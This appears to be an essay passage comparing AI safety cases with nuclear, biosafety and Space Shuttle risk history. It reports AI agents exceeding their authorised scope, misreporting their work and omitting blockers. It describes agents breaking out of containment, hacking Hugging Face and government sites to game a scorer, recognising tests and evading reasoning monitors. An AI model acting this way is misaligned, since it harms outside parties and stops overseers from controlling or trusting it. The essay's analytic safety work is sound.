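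Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London reached a similar conclusion in a different way, also in 1993. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, they showed that someone who starts with no strong opinion about a program, and then sees it run for a certain time without failing, should give it only about an even chance of running that long again. They accepted that good working methods, or a good record with similar software, should raise confidence somewhat, but they saw no way for such evidence to make a few thousand hours of testing as convincing as a billion.

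Aviation regulators worked around the problem by overseeing how software is developed instead of asking manufacturers to prove a failure rate. They require more disciplined development as the consequences of failure get worse, with written requirements, reviews, and tests that trace back to each requirement. Flight software developed this way has a very good record overall, although a badly conceived automatic system on the 737 MAX contributed to two crashes. This record supports the optimists, because it shows that an industry can be safe without being able to prove it beforehand. But the approach relies on programs that people can read line by line and on requirements that specify exactly what the program must do.

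### Nuclear power's calculations and its record

The American government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 gave the best-known early estimate of the chance of a core meltdown at a nuclear plant, about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which coined the term "safety culture", later set a target of no more than one severe core accident per 10,000 reactor-years for existing plants and one per 100,000 for new ones.

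The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. In that time the cores of five large reactors have melted or been destroyed: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years. The three at Fukushima had a single cause, so counting them as one accident is more generous to the forecasters and gives three accidents, or one per 6,700 reactor-years or so. The table compares that count with the number expected at each rate if accidents were independent.

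| Assumed rate of core damage | Accidents expected in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 reactor-years | 2 | 32 percent |
| 1 in 20,000 reactor-years | 1 | 8 percent |
| 1 in 100,000 reactor-years | 0.2 | 0.1 percent |

The record is consistent with the first rate and rather hard to reconcile with the second. It all but rules out the third for the world's reactors so far, but there is too little operating experience to judge new designs. The comparison is a little unfair to the American analysts, since they never studied a Soviet reactor like Chernobyl's. But the risk to the public comes from every reactor people build, including those nobody assessed properly.

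The calculations were useful even when the totals were wrong. The 1975 study drew attention to small leaks of cooling water and to operator errors, and the Three Mile Island accident involved both. Analysts can often tell that one weakness matters ten times as much as another even when they have little idea of the absolute risk of either.

Fukushima shows how the totals can be wrong. The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut the plant's outside power. The running reactors shut down as designed and the emergency generators started. About fifty minutes later, a tsunami some 14 metres high hit the plant. Tepco, the operator, had prepared for less than six metres. Water flooded generators, batteries and the switchgear that distributed power, and only one emergency generator, at the sixth reactor, kept supplying electricity. Three reactors melted down over the following days. Tepco's engineers had calculated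 in 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, but the company had not strengthened the plant's defences.

In a common-cause failure, one event or flaw defeats several protective layers at once. Suppose a generator fails one time in 100 when the plant needs it. If failures were independent, three generators would fail together one time in a million. Now suppose a tenth of those failures come from something that would stop every generator on the site, such as a flood or a bad batch of fuel. All three will then fail together at least one time in 1,000, and a plant with ten generators would hardly do better. An analyst who assumed independence would underestimate the risk of losing all three by a factor of 1,000, even if the arithmetic was correct.

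Nuclear power is nevertheless among the safest ways of producing energy. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data estimates that it causes about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour, while coal causes about 25, mostly through air pollution. The nuclear figure includes deaths from Chernobyl and from the evacuation around Fukushima. Higher estimates of cancer deaths from Chernobyl would raise it but leave it far below the figure for coal. Critics who cite nuclear accidents as evidence against safety culture ought to accept this result, which also supports Pinker's complaint that fear of nuclear power has led to deaths.

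Relatively few people died in reactor meltdowns because the damage from a melted reactor has limits, not because the forecasts were accurate. Meltdowns happened more often than the lower estimates implied. At Three Mile Island, the containment building held and very little radiation got out. The industry could underestimate the frequency of meltdowns by a factor of five or ten and still have relatively few deaths. Whether AI developers could safely make errors that large depends on how bad their worst accident would be, and there is no agreed estimate of that.

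### What an AI safety case would have to show

Researchers have been trying to apply these methods to AI for several years. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged companies to write safety cases and share them, and suggested that governments might one day use them to check whether companies were obeying the law. Writing a safety case requires saying what the system is supposed to do. A flight computer has written requirements, so testers can check whether it meets them. AI companies publish long descriptions of how their models should behave, but these use words such as "helpful" and "harmful", which two careful readers may apply differently to the same answer.

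The conditions of use are just as hard to state. Austin Long, a doctoral student among the safety-assurance researchers at the University of York, describes how safety engineers normally proceed in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026). Engineers first draw a boundary around the system to separate what the designer controls from the environment. If they draw it too tightly, nobody deals with some of the risks, and if they draw it too widely, the designer has to answer for things no designer can control. They then specify the environment the system is meant to operate in, and argue only that it is safe there. A driverless car, for example, might be limited to one city and dry weather.

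Either line is hard to draw for a general-purpose AI agent. People ask it to do almost anything, and it can write new software or use other AI systems during a task, so parts of the environment become parts of the system. A company could restrict an agent to sorting invoices, and it might then be quite easy to show that the agent is safe. This is the kind of tool Pinker has in mind. But companies are selling agents that do whatever office work a customer gives them, because their generality makes them valuable.

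Long concludes that it is unclear how to apply safety-engineering methods to advanced AI, or whether they work there, because anyone who tries immediately runs into unsolved scientific problems. In Long's view, these are the same problems studied in agent foundations, the theory of what it means for something to have goals and act on them. Long sees the choice between engineering and science as an emerging dividing line between people who fear advanced AI and people who think humanity will muddle through. An optimist could answer that engineers have often worked ahead of theory. They built steam engines before anyone understood thermodynamics, though a great many boilers exploded.

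So far, the easiest safety cases to write have been those for weak models. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024), published by the UK AI Security Institute, gives companies a pattern for a cyber inability argument, in which a developer uses tests of a model's hacking skill to argue that it is too poor at hacking to do serious damage. The great advantage of this argument is that nobody needs to know what the model is trying to do. Two years later, it no longer works for the best models. OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity when it released the model in November 2026, according to the system card (a developer's account of a model's abilities and risks) quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

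Once a model can do serious damage, a developer has to argue that outside safeguards will stop it or that it won't try to do any. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines the second kind of argument. In debate training, AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. The argument relies on four claims: that the system has become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it will not become much less honest once in use, and that the setting can tolerate some errors. Each claim depends on unsolved research problems. The last also limits where the argument could apply, since a model that is honest nearly all the time may be good enough as a research assistant but not for work in which one lie could be catastrophic.

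In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document the safety of any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, before continuing it. The company called full safety cases "an aspirational north star". It acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

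The guidelines include some sensible protections against another Nimrod. Bu Shuqing explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that someone outside the training team must look for flaws in the argument and write a dissenting report, which the team must answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can stop the run. Training pauses automatically if staff do not respond to a priority alarm in time. If a new weakness undermines the case, as happened with one of OpenAI's assumptions that same month, the company is supposed to pause every run that relies on it. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them, and everyone with a veto works for the company.

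### When a model recognises the test

AI developers can at least put a model through more tests in a day than Boeing could ever fly. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* gives the example of a charity whose AI agent handles donors' records and never reveals confidential information in 10,000 tests. This shows that nobody saw a leak in those tests, but people easily go on to claim that the agent will not leak in use, or even that it cannot.

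By the 3/*n* rule, an agent that completes 10,000 tests without a leak might still leak up to three times in every 10,000 tasks. A small charity might never notice failures at that rate, but a company whose agents carry out 100 million tasks a day could have 30,000 a day. Even quite large evaluations can also miss rare faults. The incidents Anthropic found, in which its models broke into other organisations' systems, occurred in about one test run in 47,000. If that was the true rate, 10,000 runs would have had an 81 percent chance of showing no such incidents.

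This is the favourable case, because the rule assumes that tests are a fair sample of real use. If a system behaves differently during tests, more tests do not help. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and cut pollution during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. People installed that software deliberately, but an AI model might learn to do something similar without anyone intending it, if training rewards good behaviour in situations that look like tests.

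AI models can often tell when they are being tested. Digital Today, a South Korean technology news site, reported OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.2 recognised existing evaluations as tests 99.72 percent of the time. OpenAI responded with a method called Deployment Simulation, which recreates the conditions of real use as closely as possible. The model recognised these simulations as tests far less often, and the method predicted most kinds of bad behaviour fairly well. The rate in real use differed from the prediction by a factor of ten or more in only one case, a form of reward hacking by GPT-5.4. This is good engineering, much like the road tests that caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions, and it may be the most hopeful development in the field, although a factor of ten is still a large error when the aim is to rule out something rare.

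It is also hard to know whether models are becoming less likely to notice that they are being tested. Forkast reported that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 16 percent of samples, compared with 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have noticed less often, or it may just have mentioned it less often. Google's experience with hidden shortcuts shows that how often a model writes about a behavior and how often it engages in it can change in opposite directions.

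Developers combine testing with other safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes defence in depth from training to release, with sealed environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and further safeguards when customers do. OpenAI has extended its monitoring for misalignment to all external use of GPT-6 Astra where the model can operate tools. This monitoring takes considerable computing power.

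These layers may share a weakness, as Fukushima's generators did. OpenAI reported in its system card that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra then showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and was better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its reasoning. As models become more capable, they may get better at both recognising tests and evading monitors, which would weaken testing and monitoring together. Multiplying the chance that a fault escapes the tests by the chance that it escapes the monitors, as if the two were independent, therefore gives a reassuring number that means very little. Mowshowitz expects, however, that monitors which see a model's actions as well as its reasoning could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, for now.

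### The model OpenAI did not release

The optimists' best evidence comes from September 2026. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October and build it into ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. The model was intended to handle more complicated work without human help. On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, the company confirmed that it had cancelled the launch because of the results of its own tests.

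*More Deceptive Than Predecessor* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two evaluations: whether it stayed within the scope of what people had authorised, and whether it reported its actions accurately. The model had used outside tools and services and gone beyond its assignment without asking permission, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). It also sometimes misled people about what it had or had not done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than before but "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and communication (*OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra*, Geo News, 2026).

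This is close to what Pinker said engineers would do. OpenAI tested a product before selling it, found that it was worse in ways that mattered, and gave up a launch that customers were expecting, although nobody had been hurt and no regulator had ordered it to. Ordinary testing also caught the kind of fault that worries the critics. The model exceeded its instructions and then misreported what it did, which is a small example of misalignment.

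OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, on 17 November. It performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that it took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, so it seems to have improved on the last released model in one of the two faults. It did worse on the other fault in two tests, where it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to fail to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this under "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce the omissions.

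The card's highlights compare the new model with GPT-6 Astra, not the cancelled model, so they don't show how much OpenAI had repaired. A release bar need not require improvement on every measure, and failing to mention a missing file is far less serious than concealing an attack. Mowshowitz is more critical. He argues that tests become more misleading as models learn to recognise them, so similar scores mean that developers are losing ground.

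The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI will act on a bad result. It is much weaker evidence about faults that do not show up in tests. If a new model has a 20 percent chance of having a serious hidden fault, and the tests would catch such a fault nine times in ten, passing lowers that chance to 2.4 percent. If the tests would catch it only one time in ten, passing lowers the chance only to 18 percent, and the developer learns almost nothing. GPT-6.1 Astra's failure does not show which detection rate is closer to the truth, because its faults were ones that the tests caught.

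One way to check whether safety tests work is to plant a fault and see whether testers find it. Anthropic researchers did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a secret aim and asked four teams to identify it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed, and it could only talk to the model, with no access to its internal workings or training data. The result is encouraging for companies examining their own models, though a fault planted by people may be easier to find than one that arises in training by itself. Regular trials of this kind would measure how often the tests miss faults, which is evidence a safety case badly needs.

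Developers also learn from failures that their tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how staff saw a new long-running model misbehave in ways the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and improved the model and its monitoring before restoring access. When it replayed some of the original situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. It concluded that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", and that developers therefore need limited, closely watched use as well as tests.

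This approach is reasonable for a company whose failures are small, but it means that part of the proof of safety comes after the developer has begun using the system internally. The tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra protected customers from a model that OpenAI had already built and was running on its own computers. OpenAI said that when it developed GPT-6 Astra, it introduced an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before internal use. But a model has to run to be tested, and until it passes, only the test environment contains it.

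## Keeping dangerous things inside the laboratory

Biologists have worked for decades with organisms that would do great harm if they escaped. Their laboratories are the nearest precedent for a company that trains and tests a model before anyone knows whether it is safe. An accidental release from a biology laboratory is a physical event, such as a microbe leaving in someone's lungs or through a cracked pipe. Laboratory staff have years of training and detailed rules, which anyone who handles smallpox has a strong personal reason to follow.

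### Four levels of containment

Most countries use a scale of four biosafety levels. At level 1, students can grow harmless bacteria on an open bench, and the main precaution is washing their hands. Level 2 covers microbes such as salmonella, which cause illness but rarely infect people through the air. Staff restrict who comes in and use a ventilated cabinet for any work that might splash or spray. Level 3 covers microbes that can cause serious disease when people breathe them in, such as the bacteria that cause tuberculosis. Fans keep the air pressure in the room lower than in the corridor, so air leaks in rather than out, and filters clean the exhaust. At level 4, which covers Ebola and smallpox, staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through gloves built into an airtight cabinet, and they sterilise all waste.

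Biosafety precautions are based on the harm a microbe could do, even if it has never escaped. In 2023, Anthropic loosely modeled its "AI Safety Levels" on this idea, with stricter safeguards for more capable models.

Few laboratories work at level 4. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* put their number at 38 worldwide around 2010. Several thousand worked at level 3, including 1,362 in the United States in 2008.

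### Escapes from trained laboratories

Janet Parker, the last person known to have died of smallpox, caught it in Birmingham, England. She was a medical photographer who worked on the floor above a university smallpox laboratory. She fell ill in August 1978, ten months after the last natural case anywhere, and died in September. Her mother also caught the disease but survived. A government inquiry concluded that the virus had come from the laboratory, though nobody has established how it reached Parker. The World Health Organization already had doubts about the safety of the laboratory, which was due to close at the end of the year.

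SARS, a coronavirus disease, killed nearly 800 people before health workers stopped its spread in July 2003. Within a year the virus had infected laboratory staff in three places. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* reports one case at a level 3 laboratory in Singapore, one at a level 4 laboratory in Taiwan, and four at a single laboratory in China. Only the Chinese laboratory, in Beijing, caused an outbreak. In the spring of 2004 a student there infected her mother, who died, and a nurse who treated her. Nine people fell ill altogether. Staff had apparently handled the virus outside high containment because they thought they had killed it.

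The Pirbright site in Surrey housed a research institute and a vaccine factory that both worked with foot-and-mouth virus. The virus is practically harmless to people but spreads fast among cattle. In August 2007 it turned up nearby, and it eventually infected animals on eight farms. Investigators concluded that it had probably leaked from damaged drains, and that lorries had carried contaminated mud off the site. The institute and the company had known for years that the drains needed work, but hadn't agreed who should pay.

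In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which helps write America's biosafety rules, discovered that one of its high-containment laboratories in Atlanta had sent anthrax bacteria to less secure laboratories in the belief that the bacteria were dead. More than 70 staff may have come into contact with live bacteria, though none fell ill. In both Beijing and Atlanta, people carried the microbes past walls and filters that had not failed, because they were sure of something false.

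The most serious case, and the most doubtful, is the influenza pandemic of 1977. A virus that had disappeared twenty years earlier came back and spread around the world, mostly among people too young to have been exposed to it before. By one estimate it killed 700,000 people. Influenza mutates constantly, but this virus was almost identical to strains from around 1950, so it had probably been kept in a freezer since then. It may have escaped from a laboratory, or researchers may have given people a live vaccine that they had not weakened enough. Nobody has proved either explanation, but either would mean that medical research caused the pandemic.

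### What the counts leave out

For a 2024 review in *The Lancet Microbe*, Stuart Blacksell and colleagues searched journals and news reports from 2000 to 2021. They found 309 laboratory infections, eight of them fatal, involving 51 pathogens, and counted 16 pathogen escapes separately. Staff had made procedural errors in 69.3 percent of the events, according to the summary in *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*.

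These counts are minimums. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, a catalogue of such accidents, notes that no earlier list is complete, partly because the lists rely on self-reporting. If one infection in ten reaches a journal or newspaper, the true number for those years is about 3,000. Deaths attract more attention than fevers, so the review's 2.6 percent fatality rate is probably too high.

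Experienced laboratory workers still get infected. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha et al., 2022) describes nine incidents that infected someone, and most of those people were highly educated and had worked with pathogens for years. Experienced staff may do more of the risky work, so this doesn't show that novices are safer.

American records are more reassuring. From 2004 to 2010, laboratories sent the CDC 639 reports of possible releases of the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. Only 11 described infections, and nobody died or infected anyone else. *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* reports that many experts consider the risk of escape low, especially where governments regulate laboratories well and enforce the rules. It also reports that investigators often can't tell how an infection happened, which makes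 it hard to prevent the next one.

### How small chances add up

Even if each laboratory is very safe, an escape from at least one of many laboratories can be likely. Suppose each has a chance *p* of an escape in a given year, and so a chance 1 − *p* of none. If escapes are independent, the chance of at least one in *n* laboratory-years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to 1,000 laboratories.

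| Yearly chance of escape per laboratory | At least one escape in a year | In ten years | In 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63 percent | over 99.9 percent | over 99.9 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 percent | 63 percent | 95 percent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 percent | 10 percent | 26 percent |

With odds of 1 in 10,000, a director could spend a whole career in one laboratory without seeing an escape and reasonably conclude that its methods work, even though an escape would still be expected somewhere in the world every ten years.

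The average also hides how much risk the worst laboratories contribute. If 990 of the 1,000 have odds of 1 in 100,000 and the other ten have odds of 1 in 1,000, those ten contribute slightly more than half of the total risk. Raising standards at the best laboratories would hardly help. This is a reason to doubt any argument about AI that relies on the habits of the most careful company.

But most escapes do not start epidemics. If one in a hundred did, escape odds of 1 in 10,000 per laboratory would give about a 3 percent chance of an epidemic in 30 years. Whether people should accept that risk depends on whether the epidemic would be more like the 2007 foot-and-mouth outbreak at Pirbright or the 1977 flu pandemic.

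### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents began bypassing their restrictions two months before they attacked another company. In May 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. Agents working on separate tasks started leaving notes for one another on an internal service, and some reached the internet. OpenAI had not enabled communication between agents or internet access. An internal team saw signs of both in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

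On 4 July the agents' activity took down the service. The leaders who handled the response did not know about the message board or what it meant. Engineers rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the notes, and testing resumed. Unlike United's warning, which failed to reach another airline's pilots in 1974, this warning failed to spread within a single company.

On 8 July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. The company ran them with weaker safeguards than its customers' models have, to find out what they could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline, but that evening one of them set up a new message board. On 11 July agents got into the servers of Hugging Face, and by the next day they had administrator-level access to several groups of its machines. They also obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents then went back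 to attacking OpenAI's own research systems, where an alert on 19 July led the company to investigate. The next day OpenAI connected the agents with the Hugging Face attack, and it disclosed this on 21 July.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity. Most of it came from an unreleased research model.

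The agents mainly wanted a passing score. Some ExploitGym tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They could work out the answers within hours, but their written reasoning showed that they expected the automated scorer to reject answers obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face, and METR concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and much less to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained.

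Both sides of the argument between Pinker and Russell can cite this case. Russell worries about a system that pursues a score and gives no weight to anything the score leaves out, such as other people's servers. Pinker expects a machine to blunder in a complicated world, and these agents did blunder badly, though they still caused real damage.

Some agents wrote that the attack was wrong and refused to take part. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face until a different agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Training may have encouraged the unauthorised conduct. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that during one training run agents increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when their proper tools did not work, and that some received rewards after doing so.

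The formula for laboratories understates the danger for a company in this position. If each of 20,000 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeds is 86 percent. With independent laboratories, the same odds would probably lead to one or two separate leaks. At OpenAI, an agent that found something useful could post it for all the others, so one success could become hundreds.

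METR's account has limits. The transcripts, about 1,300 in all, were each so long that the researchers relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse them. OpenAI could remove non-public information, though METR says that the only removals important to its conclusions are noted in the text. METR took no payment for the work, but it admits that it made some editing decisions partly by considering whether developers would invite outsiders in again.

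Anthropic has had incidents too, so the problem is not confined to OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask what motives lay behind the worst cases and how training produced them, which are questions that don't arise with a virus.

### Pausing and watching

OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running in research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Engineers then decided job by job what could resume. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run of this kind remained on hold. The reasons were the break-in and early evidence that its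 next model, Astra, might reach the company's highest threshold for hacking ability.

Before July, OpenAI monitored the work it considered riskiest, which did not include the evaluation that went wrong. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is believable, but the company made the claim after weeks of studying exactly what to look for.

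The new rules covered every training run and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools, and all tool use by Astra. Simple detectors examine the model's internal activity at every step and refer suspicious cases to slower, more expensive automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that nothing is wrong. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing as running the models being watched. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) said that investigating the hack probably used another $4 million to $15 million worth of computing. This is a lot to spend on a precaution, and few biology laboratories could stop their main work at a few days' notice.

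### The September escape

Containment failed again on 20 September. A research model in training had to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned useless results, it bypassed the restriction on internet access and sent questions to a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as admitting that its "safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The staff in Beijing and Atlanta had made the same kind of mistake when they assumed that their microbes were dead.

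The safety case had also relied on monitoring to detect a model that did get through, and the monitoring worked. The system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Staff stopped the run after two and a half hours, about two hours longer than the August rule allowed if this was an alert of the most serious kind. The response was still much faster than in July, when OpenAI's own alert came eight days after agents had got into Hugging Face's systems.

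OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all tool use by them, until it had fixed the gap and tested the repair. The pause lasted until 1 October. The company also decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the reward system had correctly penalised its behaviour. In July, training had sometimes rewarded agents for such behaviour, but this model did it despite the penalty, which makes it harder to believe that correcting the rewards will be enough.

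More incidents had come to light a few hours before OpenAI decided on the wider pause. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company was reviewing several from the summer. Its agents had found developer keys for a Department of Education website and used them to collect data. They had also reposted information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. All the information was already public. OpenAI said it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

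In November the company described a stricter system. Frontier training now takes place offline, behind three layers of isolation. Monitors track everything that frontier models do in research, and if they detect that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically and the security team gets a call. A central system can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, whatever the researcher's own program is doing. If the central system breaks down, the models stop too.

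OpenAI also set its strongest models to attack the new barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported in October that the models had broken out of hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be separate. Discovering these gaps in a test is much better than learning about them from another company's incident report. But each new research model may be better at finding gaps than the models that tested its enclosure, which limits the method.

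### A virus does not search for the gap

The defenders can take most encouragement from how fast OpenAI improved. Pirbright's operators left their drains unrepaired for years, while OpenAI cut the time it took to notice an escape from days to minutes in two months. It also disclosed both failures and stopped valuable work to deal with them. Nobody died or came close to dying. These faults fit the argument's third premise, that dangerous faults first appear in small ways.

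The harm in July probably stayed small mainly because the agents were trying to get a passing score on a test. Containment did not limit it, since the agents had already passed the barriers and kept working for days. Agents with a more harmful aim would have had the same access and the same eight days before OpenAI noticed. By September OpenAI was trying hard, with extra monitoring and a written safety case, but the safety case still relied on a barrier that did not hold.

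A virus gets through a gap in a laboratory's containment only if air, water or people happen to carry it. An AI agent that cannot finish its task may search its containment for gaps, try several and remember which ones worked. The next model may also be better at searching, which is not a concern with smallpox, so a barrier's clean record with one model is poor evidence that it will contain the next.

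Developers can switch off a model that is running on their own computers, whereas no one can switch off an escaped virus. In July the model was still running on OpenAI's computers while its agents worked inside another company's, so OpenAI could have ended the attack at any time if it had known about it. A halt within 35 seconds is therefore a real advantage over biology, but somebody or something has to notice the problem first, and in September most of the delay came between the alert and the decision to stop. The advantage would disappear if a model copied itself to computers that its developer did not control.

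AI models also have to leave containment at some point. A laboratory can keep smallpox in a freezer indefinitely, but companies build models to use them. Before release, OpenAI lets its staff use a new model for ordinary work outside the sealed environment, where it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI calls this a major change in risk and relies at that stage mainly on the model's alignment, automated filters and monitoring. The same document says that during research the company cannot yet count on alignment alone to prevent harm. OpenAI needs evidence to justify trusting the model more at the later stage, and much of that evidence comes from tests that models are increasingly able to recognise as tests.

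## How a clean record weakens caution

No AI escape in 2026 ended in disaster. Staff who watch several failures end harmlessly can treat them as warnings or conclude that the safeguards are good enough. NASA drew the second conclusion twice with the Space Shuttle. Its engineers found the faults that later destroyed two shuttles, and the agency kept flying. Pinker's argument relies on engineers continuing to look for faults for as long as a danger lasts, but at NASA, finding the faults did not prevent either accident.

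### Burnt seals on the Space Shuttle

The shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint, the second as a backup to the first. The designers intended that hot gas would never touch either ring.

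*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, reconstructs how NASA came to accept damage to the O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas burned about a twentieth of an inch off one of the rings. Engineers cut nearly twice as much from test rings, found that the rings still sealed, and concluded that they had a safety margin. When the damage came back in 1984, it was within the range they had calculated, so they treated it as expected. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, they found that gas had blown past a primary ring and left soot in front of the backup. That April, gas burned through a primary ring in another joint and damaged the backup too. NASA formally barred further launches until the problem was solved, then waived the bar for every flight that followed.

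Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept warning signs as normal because nothing bad has yet followed from them. NASA agreed to fly with a slightly scorched seal, and each later decision was a small step from the one before, though nobody there would have agreed in 1981 to fly with a seal that might burn through. Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed the rules, although she had begun the research expecting to find that they had broken them to keep to the schedule.

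On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA to wait. The forecast was far colder than for any earlier launch, and cold rubber is slower to seal a gap. NASA's managers objected that the evidence was weak, since gas had also leaked on a warm day, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their own engineers. The discussion that night focused on flights with damage. Thiokol and NASA also had the records of flights without damage, but nobody had put the two together. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster did so, and found that all four launches below 65°F (18°C) had damaged a seal between booster segments, compared with three of the 19 warmer launches from which NASA had recovered the boosters.

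### What 24 safe flights were worth

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle. Managers said about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers said closer to 1 in 100. Feynman pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions before retiring the fleet in 2011 and lost two shuttles, or about one for every 68 flights.

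*Challenger*'s last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th, so managers could cite 24 safe flights. The table shows the chance of 24 safe flights in a row at different levels of risk, with the chance of the programme's final record for comparison.

| True risk per flight | 24 safe flights in a row | Exactly two losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98 percent | 0.0001 percent |
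| 1 in 1,000 | 98 percent | 0.8 percent |
| 1 in 100 | 79 percent | 24 percent |
| 1 in 25 | 38 percent | 6 percent |

If the engineers were right, NASA still had a 79 percent chance of reaching its 25th launch without a disaster, so the safe flights were only weak evidence for the managers' estimate. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely should have ended up only 56 percent confident in the managers' figure. By the same arithmetic as the 3/*n* rule, NASA would have needed about 300 safe flights to favour that figure by 20 to one, which would have taken 33 years at the 1985 rate of nine a year. Near the end of the programme, NASA's analysts put the risk on the early flights at around 1 in 10. At that risk, the agency had only about an 8 percent chance of 24 safe flights.

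NASA had better evidence than the number of shuttles that came home, because it could inspect the seals. But it took reassurance from what it found, claiming a safety factor of three because gas had burned only a third of the way through a seal. Feynman compared this to a bridge designed to carry a certain load without damage. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under that load, the bridge has no safety factor at all, because something is happening that its designers did not expect and do not understand.

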